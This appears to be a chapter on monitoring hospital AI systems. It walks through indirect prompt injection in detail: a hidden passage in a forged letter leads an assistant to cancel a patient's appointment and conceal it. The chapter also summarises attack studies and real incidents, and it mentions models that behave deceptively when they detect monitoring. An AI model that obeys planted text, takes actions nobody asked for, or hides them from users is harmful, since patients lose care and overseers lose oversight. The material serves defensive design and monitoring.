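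Suppose the assistant has just read a referral letter and can either start a reply, with a score of 3, or start a request to cancel an appointment, with a score of −3. At temperature 1, the softmax formula gives cancellation a probability of 0.25%. Any text in the prompt can change these scores. If a passage in the letter raises the cancellation score by 5, the probability rises to 27%, and if by 7, to 73%.

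At temperature 0, the weaker passage would never work and the stronger one would work every time. Making the assistant deterministic therefore doesn't remove the flaw, and it would help an attacker who has found a passage that works, as long as the rest of the prompt stays the same.

### From a letter to a cancelled appointment

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in something the assistant will read later. An indirect attack on the hospital could go like this:

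1. An attacker sends the hospital a forged referral letter containing a passage that people can't see, for example because the text is the same colour as the page.
2. The hospital's software converts the letter to plain text and files it in the patient's chart. The conversion removes the formatting, so the hidden passage now looks like the rest of the letter.
3. A week later, the patient asks the assistant where her appointment is. The software finds the letter and adds it to the prompt.
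4. The model follows the hidden passage and asks the booking system to cancel the appointment.
5. The booking system confirms that the assistant has permission to cancel appointments, and cancels it.
6. The assistant gives the patient the clinic's address and doesn't mention the cancellation.

The attacker did not need a password because the assistant already had the necessary permission. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that people without privileges can trick a model into using its privileges for them. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. If this assistant had also been able to send email, the same letter might have led it to email the patient's chart to a stranger.

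Criminals already use a similar method against email assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. Each email carried a harmful attachment for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent. Barracuda did not report how widespread the campaign was.

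### How attacks on predictive models differ

Attackers can fool predictive models with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to produce a wrong answer. Small alterations can work because their effects add up.

A simple model might multiply the brightness of each of a scan's 10,000 pixels by a weight and add the results to get z, the quantity in the logistic formula. In this example, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.05, in whichever direction lowers z, reduces z by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5. The model's estimate of a patient's risk could then fall from 88% (z = 2) to 5% (z = −3), although the scan may look the same to a doctor. Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker with access to one can calculate how each pixel affects its output in much the same way.

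Such an attack can directly corrupt only the score. A wrong score can do harm if staff rely on it or if other software acts on it automatically, as when a bank blocks a card that its fraud model has flagged. But the attacker can only trigger or prevent actions already tied to the score. An attacker who targets the assistant may be able to choose any action its tools allow, including details such as which appointment to cancel.

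The attacker also needs control of the input. Loan applicants fill in their own forms, and anyone can send a hospital a letter. But most of a patient's readings come from the hospital's own equipment, which an attacker would first have to break into.

### Three measurements of success

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants controlled part of one item the agent was about to read, such as an email, a file or a webpage. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid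 it from the user in its final reply.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models with attacks written in advance. The models worked as agents on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a system, and could run any command inside an isolated environment. The researchers hid 56 kinds of attack in places such as file contents, file names and program output. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, as judged by a language model from the records. The rate was 15.4% when measured by rule-based checks for physical traces, such as a stolen file.

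In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote the attacks. Sixteen agents worked on each scenario, sharing notes and revising their text based on the target's responses, with up to 320 attempts between them. The most resistant target, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 of 100 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, withstood all 320 in only one scenario.

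| | Public competition | INFUSE | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | People who could see the result and try again | Attacks written in advance | AI agents that adapted to the target's responses |
| Goal | A harmful action, usually hidden from the user | A harmful action, hidden or not | A harmless action unrelated to the user's request |
| What the rate counts | Attempts | Runs | Scenarios with at least one success in up to 320 attempts |
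| Success rate | 0.5% to 8.5% | 3.2% to 41.9% | 34% to 99% |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. If a swarm breaks 34% of scenarios within 320 attempts each, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 0.13%. This is lower than the competition's 0.5%, though the models and goals also differed.

The same arithmetic works in the other direction. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

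1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%

Real attempts aren't independent. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or around 324 per scenario if participants spread them evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others or attracted fewer attempts. The 39% chance of success that a 0.5% rate implies for 100 attempts is therefore too low for easy scenarios and too high for hard ones. An attack that has already worked also has a much higher chance than 0.5% of working again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded.

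An attack counts as successful in the published results only if the model carries out the harmful action and its reply meets the concealment criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but met both conditions in only 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. The rates for the harmful action alone are more relevant to a hospital, because a cancelled appointment does harm even if the assistant mentions it.

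Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. That bound is reasonable for attackers about as skilled and patient as those in the study. But the rates exclude attacks that were visible to the user, and the agent swarm shows that attackers can become more capable.

In the swarm test, the attacker's goal was a harmless action, such as recording a set of vital signs when the user had asked to book a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model follows the wrong instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might resist more strongly if the action were obviously harmful. The harmless goals are still a fairly realistic test for the hospital, because a malicious cancellation looks just like an ordinary one.

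The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. INFUSE used a simple agent that could run any command. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial programming agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models, only 22% worked. Some would probably have failed in the original agent too, because an attack that works once can fail on a second run. INFUSE's lowest success rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut many of that model's runs short.

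### Is the problem shrinking?

Models have become harder to hijack. SecurityWeek reported that one adaptive attack on an email task succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues reported that by late 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

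The hospital's risk can also rise while its assistant and its patients stay the same, because attackers can get access to a better model. When three weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in every scenario. When the swarm ran on Argon too, the target withstood them in 87% of scenarios.

David C argues that prompt injection may never be completely fixed and that organisations can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. Companies that report progress say something similar. Google DeepMind (2025) said that no model is completely immune and that it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that one cannot solve the problem and then move on.

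The two views are compatible, and the potential harm determines which matters more. Cutting the success rate from 5% to 0.1% nearly solves the problem if the worst outcome is a silly reply. But 0.1% is still too high if an attack could disclose thousands of charts, because an attacker can make 1,000 attempts. David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

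### Attacks outside the laboratory

Injections on public webpages are rare, and most are crude. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. The false matches came from pages such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The search will have missed attacks with unusual wording. Many of the confirmed injections were meant to identify bots or protect a site's content, rather than to harm anyone.

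Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 13 models would follow such text while summarising a page. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, but was 0.2% to 1.1% when the software preserved the page's structure. The hospital converts letters to plain text, which may therefore make an attack more likely to work.

Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. But malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's search left out most social media, and neither study covered private email or documents such as referral letters.

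Some attackers want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a website that posed as software documentation and told programming agents they had to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The security company Zscaler tested 26 models in its own agent, and four made the payment.

In a larger theft in May 2026, an attacker used a Morse code message on the social network X to make two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 (OECD, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, 2026). Giskard (2026), which sells tests for AI agents, reports that about 80% of the funds came back after the token's community identified the attacker. A filter that checked only for suspicious English phrases would have missed the message.

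Injected text can also come from a legitimate supplier. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error messages with prompts for AI agents to disclose details of the user's computer and the agents' own instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. The developer who discovered them did not provide the requested information, and there is no sign that any agent did. The messages arrived over a connection with a valid security certificate, so a rule to trust anything from a known supplier would have let them through.

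### Ten thousand alarms for 95 attacks

An input classifier reads each incoming text and estimates whether it contains an injection. Like a novelty detector, it raises mostly false alarms if the inputs it looks for are rare. Nobody has published the share of hospital messages that contain an attack, but suppose it is 100 in a million, and that the classifier detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000.

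| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless inputs (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or fewer than one in 100. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. At 5 million messages a year, the hospital receives a million about every ten weeks, so staff would have to review nearly 140 alarms a day to find one or two attacks.

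A second check on flagged inputs would reduce false alarms. If it also had a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless inputs would remain flagged. In practice, the errors would overlap. For example, both checks could flag a harmless message from a patient who quotes a news story about prompt injection.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the software handles flagged messages. Blocking 10,000 harmless messages would be unacceptable. If the software instead lets the assistant answer a flagged message but not change any bookings, most patients will notice nothing, and those who do can phone the hospital.

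The 95% detection rate is also less dependable than it looks, because it is based on previously collected attacks. David C warns against blocking known phrases, since attackers can endlessly reword an attack. Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2025 study of 12 defences with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that adapted to the defences raised those rates to over 90%.

### Why a drift chart misses a successful attack

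A successful injection, like a single novel input, can be too small a change for a drift monitor to detect. If the assistant normally cancels 400 appointments a day, the count varies by about 20 in either direction by chance, so one malicious cancellation will not stand out. One bad reply among 13,700 in a day lowers the average quality score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Task completion rates can also stay high during an attack. In INFUSE, GPT-5 followed injected instructions in 26% of runs but completed the user's task in 94% of all attacked runs, about the same share as without attacks. Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs, so counting refusals would not have revealed the attacks either.

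If an attacker alters a leaflet that the assistant retrieves for hundreds of patients, cancellations may rise enough to show on a chart. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their confirmed cases. Because attackers reuse text in this way, software can group flagged inputs by similarity and show staff one example from each group.

Failed attacks may be the best early warning, because an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would need about 200 attempts on average to succeed once. David C therefore recommends logging failed tool calls. But an attacker who can practise on another hospital's copy of the same assistant may need only one attempt at the target hospital.

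The hospital's regression set should include known attacks, because an update could weaken the assistant's resistance. But passing these tests is limited evidence of resistance. Kurakin and colleagues note that by mid-2025 fixed attacks no longer worked on the leading models, although adaptive ones still did. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The hospital should therefore count distinct methods of attack rather than test messages, and have people or AI agents look for new methods.

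### Making the model harder to fool

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. They show it examples in which a document contradicts the user or the system prompt, and reward it for following the higher-ranking source. This training probably explains part of the improvement in recent models, but it only makes injections less likely to succeed and doesn't rule them out.

Ranking instructions is also difficult when a document contains legitimate ones. A referral letter might ask for a follow-up in six weeks, and the patient might tell the assistant to book whatever the letter recommends. The assistant then has to follow that request and ignore any injected instructions in the same letter. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as legitimate steps in the user's task.

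An organisation that can't retrain the model can change its prompt. Nguyen and colleagues compared several defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Explicit instructions to resist injections | 14% |
| Labels around outside content | 26% |
| Rewording outside content | 42% |
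| Classifiers built for chat safety | 44% |

Explicit instructions are easy to add and worked best, but about one attack in seven still succeeded. With them, one model completed many more of its normal tasks, while another's completion rate fell by 17 percentage points. Rewording made two of the models easier to hijack. The two classifiers were built to catch harmful conversations, so their weak results are little evidence of how well classifiers trained specifically to recognise injections would perform.

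Barracuda recommends removing invisible characters and hidden text before a document reaches the model. In the referral-letter example, this would have stopped the attack at the conversion step. It has no effect on an attack written in visible text, such as a sentence on page nine of a letter that nobody reads to the end.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

David C recommends relying more on ordinary software that restricts the system's actions than on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. Such software can be deterministic in the sense that it applies the same written rule whatever the letter contains.

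One design separates the plan from the untrusted data. A planning model receives only the patient's request and writes a list of steps, such as "find the letter, extract the recommended date, offer appointments near that date". A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and can return only a date. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. The hidden passage can still cause the reading model to return the wrong date, but it can't add a cancellation to the plan. The reading model's risk is then close to that of a classifier, since an attacker can cause a wrong answer but can't start an action.

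This design suits predictable tasks but is less useful when the next step depends on the document's contents, as when a patient asks the assistant to do whatever the letter recommends. If the hospital lets the planning model read the letter to handle such requests, it loses the protection. A wrong value can also do harm, for example if the reading model extracts a fraudster's phone number and the software sends test results to it.

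**Narrow permissions** limit the damage even if every other defence fails. The booking system could give the assistant access only to the chart of the patient who has logged in, whatever the model requests. A successful attack would then affect one patient rather than thousands. David C also endorses a rule that a model reading someone's content should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, once the assistant opened a letter from an outside sender, it could not cancel appointments until the next conversation.

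Permissions can't prevent misuse of an action the assistant needs. For example, it must be able to cancel if patients are to cancel through it. Strict rules also make the assistant less useful, since many patients want to act on a letter they have just received. The hospital has to decide how far to trust each source, which is difficult when even a supplier's official tool can return injected instructions.

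**Confirmation** requires a person to approve an action before it happens. Google includes it among Gemini's defences, and Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and for changes to suppliers' details. In the hospital's case, the booking system could show the patient the question "Cancel your heart clinic appointment on 14 January?" The booking system should generate this question itself from the details of the request, because a hijacked model might describe the cancellation as a routine update.

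People may also approve requests without reading them. If the assistant asks for confirmation 20 times for every important decision, patients will learn to press "yes". The hospital should therefore require confirmation only for actions that are hard to reverse or that disclose information. Some approvals also need someone with the right knowledge, because a patient who can recognise an unwanted cancellation may not notice a changed dose.

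### Logs that connect content to actions

Most chat logs record what the patient wrote and what the assistant replied. In the referral-letter attack, both would look normal. The hospital needs a log that also records everything the model read, where it came from, and every action the model requested:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Patient asks where her appointment is | Patient, logged in |
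| 09:14:03 | Software adds referral letter to the prompt | Outside sender, not verified |
| 09:14:05 | Model requests cancellation | Assistant |
| 09:14:05 | Booking system cancels appointment | Booking system |
| 09:14:07 | Assistant gives the clinic's address | Assistant |

The patient asked a question, but the assistant cancelled a booking just after reading an outside document. Software can check for this pattern without recognising any attack text, so the check also works on attacks with new wording. It must run before the booking system acts to hold the cancellation for approval, because an overnight check can only help staff repair the damage.

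Actions are rarer than messages, which improves the base rate. Suppose a million inputs lead to 20,000 booking changes, and the check flags 100 legitimate ones because the patient's request was too vague for the software to match. If five of the 100 attacks succeed and the check catches all five, staff review 105 cases instead of 10,094, and one in 21 is a real attack. The check doesn't detect the 95 failed attacks, so the input classifier is still useful as a warning of attempts.

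Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents' action logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so software has to review them first. The log must also track content over time. If the assistant saves a summary of the letter in its notes and acts on it a month later, the log entry for that action should link back to the original letter.

An engineer can tell from a log that the letter came before the cancellation, but not whether it caused it. To find out, the engineer can replay the conversation with and without the letter in a copy of the system that isn't connected to real bookings. The assistant's output varies, so one replay of each version would prove little. If the assistant cancels in 12 of 20 replays with the letter and in none of 20 without it, the letter almost certainly caused the cancellation. This test requires the hospital to have kept the exact text the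 model received, because someone who opens the original letter may not see the hidden passage.

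## A monitoring plan for one predictive and one generative system

The hospital has to run several monitors at once, because the log it uses to detect a hijacked assistant can't show that a sepsis score has lost its calibration. The plan below assumes that the score covers 1,000 patients a month and the assistant now handles 20,000 conversations a day.

| Failure | Monitor | Data it needs | Usual delay | Blind spot | First response |
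|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score: faulty data feed | Checks for impossible values and blank fields | Each chart entry | Minutes | Wrong values that look plausible | Hide the affected scores and repair the feed |
| Score: different mix of patients | Number of alerts and distribution of scores | Scores only | About a month | Concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged | Check the feed, then review 30 recent alerts |
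| Score: more errors | Sensitivity, calibration and share of alerts that were right | Confirmed diagnoses | One to five months | Outcomes that the alerts themselves changed | Have doctors review missed cases and false alerts |
| Score: novel patient | Distance from familiar patients | The patient's chart | Seconds | A rare disease with ordinary readings | Display "cannot assess" and send a nurse |
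| Assistant: altered model | Change detector on the model's endpoint | Log probabilities or very short replies | Hours to a day | Changes elsewhere in the product | Run the regression set at once |
| Assistant: worse answers | Regression set, sent every night through the assistant itself | Test messages and a way to mark the replies | A day | Requests missing from the set | Return to the old version or switch models |
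| Assistant: unfamiliar request | Distance from test messages, and disagreement between repeated answers | The message | Seconds | Errors that the model repeats every time | Pass the message to staff |
| Assistant: prompt injection | Check of each action against the patient's request | Log of everything the model read and tried to do | None: it runs before the action | Harmful text in a reply | Hold the action and isolate the document |
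| Assistant: a fault nobody listed | Clinicians who read 1% of conversations | Full conversations | Days to years | Rare faults | Search the logs for similar cases |

These delays end when the alarm goes off, but a response may come much later. At monitoring workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST, participants asked who can act on a finding and said the plan for handling an anomaly was unclear. Each alarm therefore needs a named person on duty with the authority to restrict the system or switch it off.

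### Four faults and the alarms they set off

Four hypothetical faults show that the monitors overlap very little: sepsis becomes rarer, a provider updates the assistant's model without notice, a parent asks about a new medicine, and a forged letter carries a hidden instruction. A dash means that the monitor should not raise an alert.

| Monitor | Rarer sepsis | Silent update | New medicine | Hidden instruction |
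|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sepsis alerts | After a month | – | – | – |
| Calibration of the score | After a month | – | – | – |
| Sensitivity of the score | – | – | – | – |
| Change detector | – | After ten hours | – | – |
| Regression set | – | Next morning | – | – |
| Distance from test messages | – | – | – | – |
| Disagreement between answers | – | – | Within seconds, if the answers differ | – |
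| Check on each action | – | – | – | Before the cancellation |
| Clinicians reading 1% | – | Within a week | 1% chance | 1% chance |

In the earlier example, the share of patients with sepsis falls from 10% to 2%, which lowers the expected number of alerts from 170 a month to 114. Chance normally moves the count by about 12, which puts a control chart's lower alarm line at 134. The chart would almost certainly raise an alarm at the end of the first month.

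The calibration check shows that the score now overstates the risk, which staff could easily miss if they took the fall in alerts as purely good news. When sepsis was common, 47% of flagged patients and 2.4% of the others developed it. At those rates, the hospital would expect 75 cases from the new month's 114 flagged and 886 unflagged patients, but doctors confirm only about 20.

The sensitivity chart should not raise an alarm, because the score still catches 80% of cases. But that figure is now based on 20 cases a month instead of 100, so it varies by chance more than twice as much. If the hospital leaves the alarm line at 68%, the chart will raise a false alarm about one month in twelve. A team that trusted that alarm would search for missed cases when the real problem was too many false alerts.

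The silent update affects only messages about prescriptions, which make up 22% of traffic. It lowers the share of acceptable replies to these messages from 95% to 85%. An hourly check of log probabilities would detect the new model after about ten hours. If the provider doesn't return log probabilities, a daily check of short replies should detect it the next day. Neither check shows whether patients are worse off.

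The regression set can detect the drop in acceptable replies about prescriptions. Of its 1,000 messages, 250 are about prescriptions, and the number of acceptable replies to those falls from about 238 to 213. Testing this group alone would detect the fall more than nine times in ten. The overall score drops only from 95% to 92.5%, and a test on that score would miss the change over a third of the time.

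Clinicians who read 200 conversations a day would find about 101 bad replies in a week instead of the usual 70, an increase well beyond the normal variation of about eight. The action check would find nothing, because the assistant still does what patients ask.

The hospital should rule out a change in its own documents before attributing wrong replies to the model. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend testing document retrieval separately from the written answer, since an error in either can make the reply wrong.

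The third fault is a single message in which a parent asks how much of a newly launched medicine to give a child. The message resembles the many dose questions the hospital has tested, so the distance monitor does not flag it. The software also asks the model the question ten times and gets four different doses, so the message goes to a pharmacist.

But the model might confuse the medicine with an older one that has a similar name, and give the older medicine's dose all ten times. No automatic monitor would then raise an alert. The hospital could address this with a written rule that a pharmacist answers any question about a dose if it names a medicine that isn't on an approved list. Misspelled names would also go to the pharmacist, which takes some time but is safer than letting the model answer.

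The last fault is the forged referral letter with a hidden instruction to cancel an appointment. We assume the attacker has reworded the instruction until input classifiers no longer detect it. The patient asks only where her appointment is, so the action check flags a cancellation she didn't request and holds it. No other monitor is likely to detect a single extra cancellation.

A small change to the attack would get it past the action check. If the hidden text instructed the assistant to give the patient a fraudster's phone number, the assistant would take no action for the check to hold. The hospital could also have software compare every phone number and web address in a reply with the hospital's directory. This would catch a fraudulent number or address however the attack was worded, but not harmful advice that contained neither.

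### How long human review takes

Clinicians read 1% of the 20,000 daily conversations, or 200. If a fault occurs in a share r of conversations, the average wait until someone reads an example is

days = 1 / (200 × r)

| Fault rate | Faulty conversations a day | Average wait | Wait for a 95% chance | Average number of faults by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 5 days | 15 days | 100 |
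| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 50 days | 150 days | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 500 days | About 4 years | 100 |

The final column gives the average number of faults that will have occurred by the time a clinician reads one. It is always 100, however rare the fault, because clinicians read one conversation in 100. If they recognise only half of the faulty replies they read, both the wait and the number of faults double.

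For each possible fault, the hospital can therefore ask whether it could accept 100 cases before anyone noticed. It could probably accept 100 clumsy parking directions, but not 100 wrongly cancelled heart appointments or 100 charts sent to strangers. Software should check those actions every time, along with any dose, any message to an outside address and any mention of chest pain. Sampling is suitable for poor tone, unclear wording, missing details and other faults that do little harm individually.

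Reading more conversations helps, but slowly. To cut the average from 100 faults to ten, clinicians would have to read 2,000 conversations a day.

Clinicians can find more faults without reading more conversations if the conversations are chosen carefully. Suppose software picks out the riskiest 2,000 conversations each day, and these contain 80% of the faults. Clinicians could read 100 of them and another 100 chosen at random from all traffic. They would then find about one in every 22 faults, compared with one in 100 if they chose all 200 conversations at random. But they would find only one in 200 of the faults that the software doesn't recognise as risky.

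The random half is still worth keeping because a clinician may notice a kind of fault that nobody thought to design an automatic check for.

### Cost, privacy and other practical limits

Reviewing 200 conversations a day at two minutes each takes about one and a half full-time staff over a year. Automatic tests cost less, but their cost depends on how widely the hospital uses them. A nightly run of 1,000 test messages adds 5% to the assistant's traffic. Asking every question another ten times would add 1,000%, while repeating only questions about doses would add 20% if they make up 2% of the total. Some participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said organisations may avoid monitoring because of the cost.

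Privacy problems are harder to solve with money, because the logs needed to replay an attack include patients' charts and letters. Removing names is only a partial safeguard. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could still identify its user. One compromise is to let engineers see a log of times, document numbers and actions, but require a named person to approve any access to the full text.

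Deleting old logs protects patients too, but it makes rare faults harder to trace. If the hospital deletes logs after six months and finds a fault affecting 1 in 100,000 conversations after 500 days, it can trace only about 36 of the 100 affected conversations. It could keep the short action log longer than the full text, which would at least preserve a record of wrong bookings.

Alarm fatigue depends on what staff must do in response to each alarm. At the rates assumed earlier, staff could review the action check's holds, about two booking changes a day, but not the 200 false alarms an input classifier would produce. Patient feedback has a similar problem. A workshop participant warned that people ignore automatic surveys or answer only when they are unhappy.

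Alarm thresholds also need a baseline, and some organisations never record one. Without one, if 92% of the assistant's replies are acceptable in its first measured month, nobody can tell whether that is normal or a decline. Before launch, the hospital should run the sepsis score silently and send the regression set through the assistant twice. It should save the replies as well as their marks, so a new judge can rescore them after the provider has retired the old model.

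Even with a baseline, the hospital may not find the cause of a change because, as Chishti and colleagues point out, providers rarely disclose the details of their updates. The provider knows when it changed something but not which patients received bad advice. Rao and colleagues describe this division as a general obstacle and note that trade secrets and privacy promises to customers can stop either side from sharing what it knows.

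A contract can close part of the gap. The hospital could ask for notice of changes, a version label on every reply, continued access to old versions for a minimum period, and a contact who responds to alarms. A large hospital group might get these terms, but a small clinic buying a standard product probably has to accept whatever the provider offers.

### NIST's six categories

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which are a useful test of whether the hospital's plan is complete.

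| Category | What it measures | Coverage in the hospital's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Most of the monitors |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Data-feed checks, but not uptime or speed |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Clinicians' reading, but not how staff use the alerts |
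| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | The action check |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | None |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects, such as those on human flourishing | None |

The hospital can cover operational monitoring with ordinary software tools, but human factors need more thought. A sepsis score can stay accurate while nurses stop opening its alerts, so the hospital should also track how often and how quickly staff respond. Zhou lists six risks for language-model features in regulated software, and two of them, privacy leaks and unfair treatment of some groups, would need separate tests.

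NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 to develop the categories. It reports over 250 participants, although the attendance figures for the three events add up to 216. It also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through their references and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme.

This method works for listing the problems practitioners encounter, but not for measuring how common each one is. NIST took notes instead of recording the sessions, so its quotations are near-verbatim. The literature search stopped in June 2025, before much of the work on silent model changes and adaptive prompt injection was published.

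Many of the gaps the report found affect all six categories. Monitoring methods and tools lack trusted standards, organisations share little information about incidents, and outsiders can't see much of a model's workings. The report also lists barriers, such as rapid product changes, competitive pressure and a shortage of qualified staff.

Other problems are each specific to one category. For functionality, organisations lack baselines and reliable correct answers to check against. For operations, they struggle to combine logs from systems spread over many machines. For security, the only category-specific barrier is deceptive behaviour by a model that detects the monitoring. Prompt injection isn't listed separately, although it is one of the hospital's main risks.

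Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the report suggests that researchers may have neglected the subject. One participant asked how to record the ways the system changes users' behaviour. At the hospital, for example, patients might message the assistant about symptoms they would once have phoned about, and none of the technical monitors would detect the change.

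Basic questions remain open, including who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation. The hospital's plan settles these questions for one site, with thresholds that suit its number of patients and tolerance for harm. Another hospital could copy the monitors but would have to work out its own thresholds.

### What the law and supervisors require

The EU's AI Act applies its main monitoring duties to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, so both predictive and generative models can qualify. A sepsis score sold as a medical device probably would, and an assistant that decides how urgently patients need care might. An assistant that only books appointments probably would not.

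*Article 72* of the amended EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk, and a written plan must describe it. Companies that already monitor a product under other EU law, as makers of medical devices do, can add these duties to their existing plan.

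The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* covers deployers, such as the hospital. They must monitor the system according to its instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the deployers' duties and the technical requirements for high-risk systems. Both will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, including a template that will be voluntary because the amendment removed the Commission's power to impose one.

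The postponement doesn't name Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the providers' duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for systems under the main group of product laws. The duty's practical effect is doubtful for now, because the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't apply yet.

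A high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply is also exempt until its design changes significantly, so a provider that replaces the model behind an exempt assistant may bring it under the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has issued final guidance on how a manufacturer can get planned updates authorised in advance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer then doesn't need a new application for each update, provided it makes the changes exactly as planned. An unannounced update by the model's supplier would be hard to fit into such a plan.

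The FDA's broader guidance dates from January 2025 and covers a device's whole life, including monitoring after release. Chen (2026), a medical-technology specialist, still described it as a draft in May 2026. The final version is on the B-list of an FDA agenda. Both documents concern "AI-enabled device software functions", a term that covers predictive and generative models alike. Whether the software counts as a medical device matters more, and this is likely for the sepsis score but less likely for an assistant that handles bookings.

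US bank supervisors do make the distinction. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes sound practice as comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring the model as customers and markets change, including models bought from vendors. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards.

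The guidance excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", along with deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical or economic theory behind it. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not its chatbot or tax calculator. The bank's general risk management is supposed to determine the controls for anything the guidance excludes.

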